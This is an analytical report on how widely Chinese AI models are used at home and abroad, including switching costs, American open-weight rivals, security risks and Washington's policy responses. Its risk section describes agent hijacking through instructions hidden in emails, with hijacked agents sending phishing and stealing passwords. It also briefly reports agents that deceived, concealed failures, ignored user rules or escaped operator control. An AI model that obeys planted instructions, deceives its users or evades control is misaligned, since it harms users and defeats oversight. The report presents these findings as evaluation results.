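In Vietnam, a poorer country, an American assistant handles the local language well enough for everyday use. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á về tỷ lệ* cites Google's figure that Vietnamese users write 89 percent of their Gemini prompts in Vietnamese. About 28 percent of working-age people there use AI, compared with an average of 16 percent for developing countries.

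Distribution fits the data on DeepSeek use better than cost or language does. In many places where people use DeepSeek heavily, Huawei and other Chinese companies sell phones with it as the default chatbot, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Microsoft adds that Huawei and other Chinese firms promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecom services. Chinese embassies have announced more AI cooperation than American ones, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this affects which chatbot people use.

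The two researchers conclude that Chinese chatbots spread once they were good enough, and that price, language and diplomacy don't explain the patterns they found. Their conclusion explains the timing of the surge but not the differences between countries, because people in Yemen and Germany got the same R1.

The argument about cost and language is stronger for organisations that build their own tools, because they can adapt an open-weight model to a local language. But open models in general have this advantage, not just Chinese ones. In the Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*, an interviewee describes users in Africa turning to Meta's Llama or Chinese models, and to small African models such as InkubaLM.

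Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI services and owns part of OpenAI. Its figures for China also have a serious weakness.

### AI Plus and use inside China

The main targets of the Chinese government's August 2025 AI Plus (AI+) programme are for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The programme also aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The 2027 and 2030 targets cover devices as well as software, so surveys of chatbot users don't directly measure progress towards them.

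The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), an official body that surveys internet use, reports very fast growth in the number of people using generative AI:

| Date | Users in China | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.6% |
| June 2025 | 515 million | about 37% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% |
| Mid-2026 | over 700 million | over 50% |

The user figures for 2025 come from China Daily (2025) and Huanqiu, and the latest from 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. More than half of the increase in users came in the first half of 2025, when R1 made DeepSeek famous. AI Plus began after that, so it can't have caused the fastest growth.

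Microsoft's estimate for China is much lower, with only 16.4 percent of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI in early 2026. That must be far too low, because even 16.4 percent of China's entire population is only about 230 million people, and Doubao alone had 382 million monthly users in May. Microsoft starts with data from its own products and adjusts them for each country's mix of devices, which probably works badly in a country where most people use AI through Chinese phone apps. The same problem may explain why Microsoft gives DeepSeek 89 percent of the Chinese market when Doubao has almost three times as many users. Since China has about a sixth of the world's people, Microsoft's global average of 18.8 percent is probably too low as well.

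CNNIC's total is more plausible, although it may include people who use AI only occasionally. QuestMobile's count of 499 million monthly users excludes AI features built in by phone makers or added to other apps, which could account for much of the difference. The average person in QuestMobile's data opened AI apps about 93 times a month and spent about three hours in them, or about two minutes each time. In CNNIC's survey, 76 percent of users asked AI to answer questions, while only a third used it for work summaries, meeting notes or slides.

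There is less evidence about companies. 郑 reports that more than 30 percent of manufacturers above the official size threshold use AI. That figure can include any kind of AI, such as cameras that check products for faults, and it doesn't show how much of a factory's work depends on AI. It also can't be compared with the 55 percent of American businesses in Ramp's data that pay for AI, because Ramp covers all industries.

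### Use in China and use of Chinese AI

The argument that China is winning AI adoption combines two claims: that people and companies in China use AI a lot, and that people elsewhere use Chinese AI. A Guangdong factory that runs Qwen supports the first, and an American startup that runs DeepSeek supports the second. JPMorganChase lists both in one sentence, as parts of a single strategy to spread AI widely.

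Chinese companies' success at home is weak evidence of success abroad, because they face little American competition in China. OpenAI stopped serving China in July 2024. More than 90 percent of Chinese users said in a 2025 CNNIC survey that a domestic model was their first choice, but most of them couldn't easily use ChatGPT.

Stanford's AI Index ranks countries by the share of their people who use generative AI, regardless of whose models they use. It placed the United States 24th, which commentators sometimes cite as a sign that America is losing. The rank matches Microsoft's for the second half of 2025, when 28.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI. A student in Dubai who starts using ChatGPT adds to the United Arab Emirates' share even though an American company gains the user, and an American who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek leaves the American share unchanged.

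By the second quarter of 2026, the United States had risen to 21st in AI use, with 33 percent, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73 percent, but few people would conclude from this that it is winning the AI race.

China leads easily in the number of people who use AI within one country. Its 700 million users are about twice the entire population of the United States. Most of its other first places also come from its home market, apart from a few countries where American services are hard to get:

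| Measure | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of assistant apps, 2025 | United States | ChatGPT and Gemini 1.15 billion, DeepSeek and Dola 186 million |
| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | United States | 93%, against about 6% for China |
| Chatbot use in Belarus, late 2025 | China | DeepSeek 56% |
| AI apps inside China, May 2026 | China | Doubao 382 million monthly users |
| Share of people using any AI, mid-2026 | United Arab Emirates | 73% of those aged 15 to 64 |
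| Number of people using any AI, mid-2026 | China | over 700 million |

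## How lasting the lead could be

Chinese models took a sustained lead over American ones on OpenRouter only in March 2026. "Winning" implies that the lead will last, which requires customers to stay when a rival offers something slightly cheaper or better. They might stay because moving is expensive, their staff depend on a tool tied to one model, they have built products on that model, or they trust its maker more than the alternatives.

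### What keeps a customer

Switching costs are what a company spends on changing models besides the price of the new one, such as the cost of testing it, rewriting instructions and fixing whatever breaks. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a model and a rival would do the same work for $16,000. If switching takes $30,000 of engineers' time, it pays for itself in seven and a half months, and few companies would bother if they expected a better offer within three. If switching costs $2,000, it pays for itself in two weeks, and the company can switch again whenever prices change.

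DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that it would need six months to replace one embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

Customers can be slower to leave a tool than a model. VKTR, a business technology site, argues that as switching gets easier, lasting advantages will come from the systems around a model, such as daily workflows, developer tools and stored memory. For example, The Information reported in July that many companies were staying with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, despite surging costs and much better Chinese models. But those companies had moved to Claude Code only since late 2025, often from GitHub Copilot or Cursor, so popular tools can also lose customers quickly.

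DeepSeek could build a similar hold through its own agent software, DeepSeek Harness. Other Chinese model makers reach many of their foreign users through American hosts and products, whose owners can replace the model without the maker's permission.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a model's maker. Supporters of open models argue in an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) that companies don't want to become "locked into a single provider". But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that researchers at a Chinese state academy have described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. A company that trains and runs Qwen on Alibaba's cloud could become dependent in this way, but this is less likely for Airbnb, which runs Qwen on servers in the United States and has no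 contract with Alibaba.

### Easy to adopt, easy to leave

Chinese models won customers partly because businesses can switch AI suppliers easily, which also makes those customers easy to lose. In May, Ramp (2026) reported that 52 percent of the businesses paying Anthropic or OpenAI paid both, and that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. In September, 43.8 percent of all businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 55.9 percent paid for any AI, so at least half of the businesses that bought AI must have paid both labs. A business with two accounts can move work between them without a new contract.

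Ramp wrote in October that switching between models was becoming even easier. It has an interest in saying so, because in August it launched a product that lets customers do this, as Renascence's *Ramp Router* (2026) describes. But OpenRouter's rankings support the claim. Between May and October, first place passed from Tencent to DeepSeek, then to Xiaomi, OpenAI and back to DeepSeek.

Despite this turnover, Chinese models as a group stayed ahead, because many customers who left one Chinese model chose another. In July, the top five models came from five different Chinese companies, Axios reported. With that many competing companies, China can keep its lead when one of them disappoints. But by late November, DeepSeek accounted for about two-thirds of the tokens processed by Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine, so the lead now depends much more on one company.

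Derived products seem to last longer than API traffic. Meta's Llama had lost its entire share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter by August 2025. Yet about 10 percent of new derived models still used it as a base in March 2026, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. That share was down from about 40 percent in late 2023, so derived products gave Llama only partial protection.

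### American rivals and Kimi K3.1 Pro

American companies released several open-weight models in the second half of 2026:

- **Thinking Machines**, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first in July, the week K3 came out. It designed the model for extensive customisation.
- **Nvidia** was expanding its Nemotron family in July and released models for business use in October. Ramp and the accounting firm EY were soon tuning them for financial documents, according to PYMNTS.
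- **Reflection**, a startup, released a model for companies to run on their own servers the same week as Nvidia. It had more than 40 launch partners, including AWS and Microsoft.
- **Meta** was among the American companies offering open models in August, according to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.
- **Amazon** had the best American open-weight model, Ergo, at the start of December. On Raschka's measure it was 177 days behind the best closed models, so the other American open models were further back.

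Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model from any country at that date, was 93 days behind. It improved most over K3 on multi-step work. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 13 to 67 percent, Franzen reports. On a test of business-software workflows, its score rose from 58 to 73 percent. Scientific computing is a weak point. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38 on a test of this, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63 and GPT-6 Astra scored 68.

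Moonshot also cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The session that Dubach logged with K3 would cost about $4.90 at these rates instead of $7.30. The same tokens would cost about $12 with Claude Fable 5.2. But Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 5 has the same list prices for input and output, so a company that switches from Sonnet to K3.1 Pro would have to benefit from the model's ability or its open weights.

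Ergo's 84-day lag behind K3.1 Pro matters for difficult work but much less for routine tasks. By Raschka's measure, Ergo matched the best closed models of early June 2026. When Lindy moved to DeepSeek V4 Flash that month, even the larger V4 Pro was some months behind the closed models. These estimates come from different tests, but Ergo is probably capable enough for much of the work that American companies gave to Chinese models in the spring and summer.

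Price may therefore be a bigger obstacle for American open models than ability. The House committees concluded in November that no American open model yet offered the price and performance customers wanted. Chinese makers can also respond quickly. DeepSeek and MiniMax cut prices in the same week that Nvidia and Reflection released their models, and MiniMax claimed a 70 percent reduction in cost.

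### Risks of the service and risks of the weights

Some companies avoid Chinese models for security reasons, whatever they cost. The risks depend on where the model runs. A company that uses DeepSeek's own API sends its text to a business that must obey Chinese law. If the company runs the weights on an American server, the text doesn't have to leave the country. The House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, but other risks remain:

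| Risk | Chinese-run API | Weights on a US server |
|---|---|---|
| The maker receives customers' data | Yes | No, if the server is secure |
| The maker raises prices or ends the service | Yes | Only for future versions |
| An outsider tricks the model into harmful actions | Yes | Yes |
| The model gives censored or slanted answers | Yes | Yes |
| The model has hidden harmful behaviour | Possible | Possible |
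| Washington restricts its use | Yes | Yes |

The best public evidence on the third and fourth risks comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. CAISI tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

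A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did much better. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so the results apply to companies that host the model themselves. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models CAISI tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. The DeepSeek result is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general, though a company whose agents read emails from strangers still has some reason to prefer a closed American model.

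The American centre and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of K3 in July, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Readers can infer little from a high score about how easily an attacker could hijack a company's K3 agent.

In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. It also found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A company that summarises Chinese news has far more reason to worry about this than one that reviews code in English.

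Models can also break their users' rules. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In September, Reuters identified at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or evaded restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. American agents have behaved similarly, and some have escaped their operators' control. No Chinese agent is known to have done that on its own.

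The House report also cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn. A bank can't protect itself from such an attack by refusing to use DeepSeek.

Hidden behaviour is the hardest risk to assess. The committees warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system could have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash says it treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. This check can detect changes made to the file after its maker published it, but not anything the maker hid in it beforehand. Limiting what a model may do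 gives more protection, whether the model is Chinese or American.

### Pressure from Washington

A company that is satisfied with a model's security still has to consider whether the model will remain legal to use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, referring to distillation, said in July that the government could sanction the makers of foreign models if those models were "stealing from our great companies", eWeek reports. Uren (2026) wrote that month in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to the organisations on it. By November 18, officials had not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies in response, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*.

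Adding Moonshot to the Entity List might do little to stop American use of its models. Z.ai is already on the list, and Coinbase still tried its GLM-5.2 as a default model, because the list limits sales to Z.ai rather than downloads from it. Sanctions that banned payments would hurt Moonshot more, since K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with the company.

The most detailed American case against Chinese models is the report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China released on November 20. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months investigating Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere:

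- **Airbnb** uses customised Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- **DoorDash** has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- **Anysphere** built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which became public only after an independent developer identified it.

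Most of the report's 12 recommendations would limit Chinese models or make them easier to find. The chairmen want to ban the models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. An October order already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

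Another recommendation, reported in Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, is a national programme for American open-weight models that would provide public computing power and "lawful access" to frontier models for training. Makers of American open models could then legally learn from frontier models, which officials accuse Chinese labs of doing without permission. Congress was already advancing a bill in September to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

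In their report, the chairmen also warn that if Chinese models become entrenched, removing them will take years and cost taxpayers billions, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They base this on the removal of Huawei and ZTE network equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme. But their evidence about AI suggests a shorter time. They write that replacing a model can take months, and DoorDash's longest estimate was six months. Companies can also replace their models at the same time, so six months of work at each one doesn't add up to years for the whole economy.

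Finding all the models could take much longer, because developers can modify and rename a Chinese model, then sell it inside another product, as Anysphere did. Customers who don't know that a product contains Kimi won't know to remove it.

Political pressure can discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though NDTV could not establish whether the plan was gaining support. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It also has a commercial reason to do so, because SpaceX, which bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, in August, is developing its own Grok models with Cursor's help.

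### What would survive

One common reply to proposals for a ban is that nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Kristy Loke, a fellow at MATS Research, told Bloomberg that the situation was "very different from the banning of Huawei 5G". A ban could still make it illegal for companies to run the weights, and large companies would probably comply. The weights would also become outdated. A company that kept K3.1 Pro for another year would be using a model about 15 months behind the best closed models.

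The second reply is that an American ban wouldn't bind other countries. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices at home while Chinese manufacturers gained ground abroad. In the 2025 study, more than half of OpenRouter's use came from outside the United States. But OpenRouter and many of the companies that host Chinese models are American. If a ban covered hosting, their foreign customers would have to find other hosts or use the services of the Chinese makers, which are short of chips.

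CNAS (2026) opposes both a ban and ignoring the risks. It recommends building better evidence about Chinese models while acting directly against their developers.

OpenAI's Luna is a small test of how an equally cheap American model might do. Even in the September week when it led OpenRouter after its price cut, Luna had about 14 percent of all tokens, while Chinese models had at least 48 percent. But Luna is closed, so companies that wanted to run or modify the weights themselves couldn't use it in place of Chinese models. An open American model at the same price could compete for those customers too.

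The likely effects differ by type of use:

| Type of use | If the US banned Chinese models | If an American open model were equally good and cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Requests through an American marketplace or host | Would stop | Could move within days |
| A model embedded in a larger American system | Would take months to replace | Would probably stay until the next redesign |
| A product built on a Chinese model, such as Harvey's Tenet | Would need a new base model | Could change base at the next version |
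| Use inside China | Would continue | Would mostly continue |
| Use in other countries | Would mostly continue, partly through new hosts | Would depend on local price and distribution |

Companies that post-train a Chinese model lose more by switching, but they keep their most valuable assets. Harvey would have to repeat the training on another model and check the results, which could take months, but it could reuse its legal data and tests. It had also customised American models before it chose Kimi.

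Chinese models are most likely to keep their users inside China, followed by countries such as Belarus and Cuba, because American services barely compete in these places. The OpenRouter traffic that XTB relied on is among the easiest to lose, because customers can often replace a Chinese model by changing its name in a line of code.
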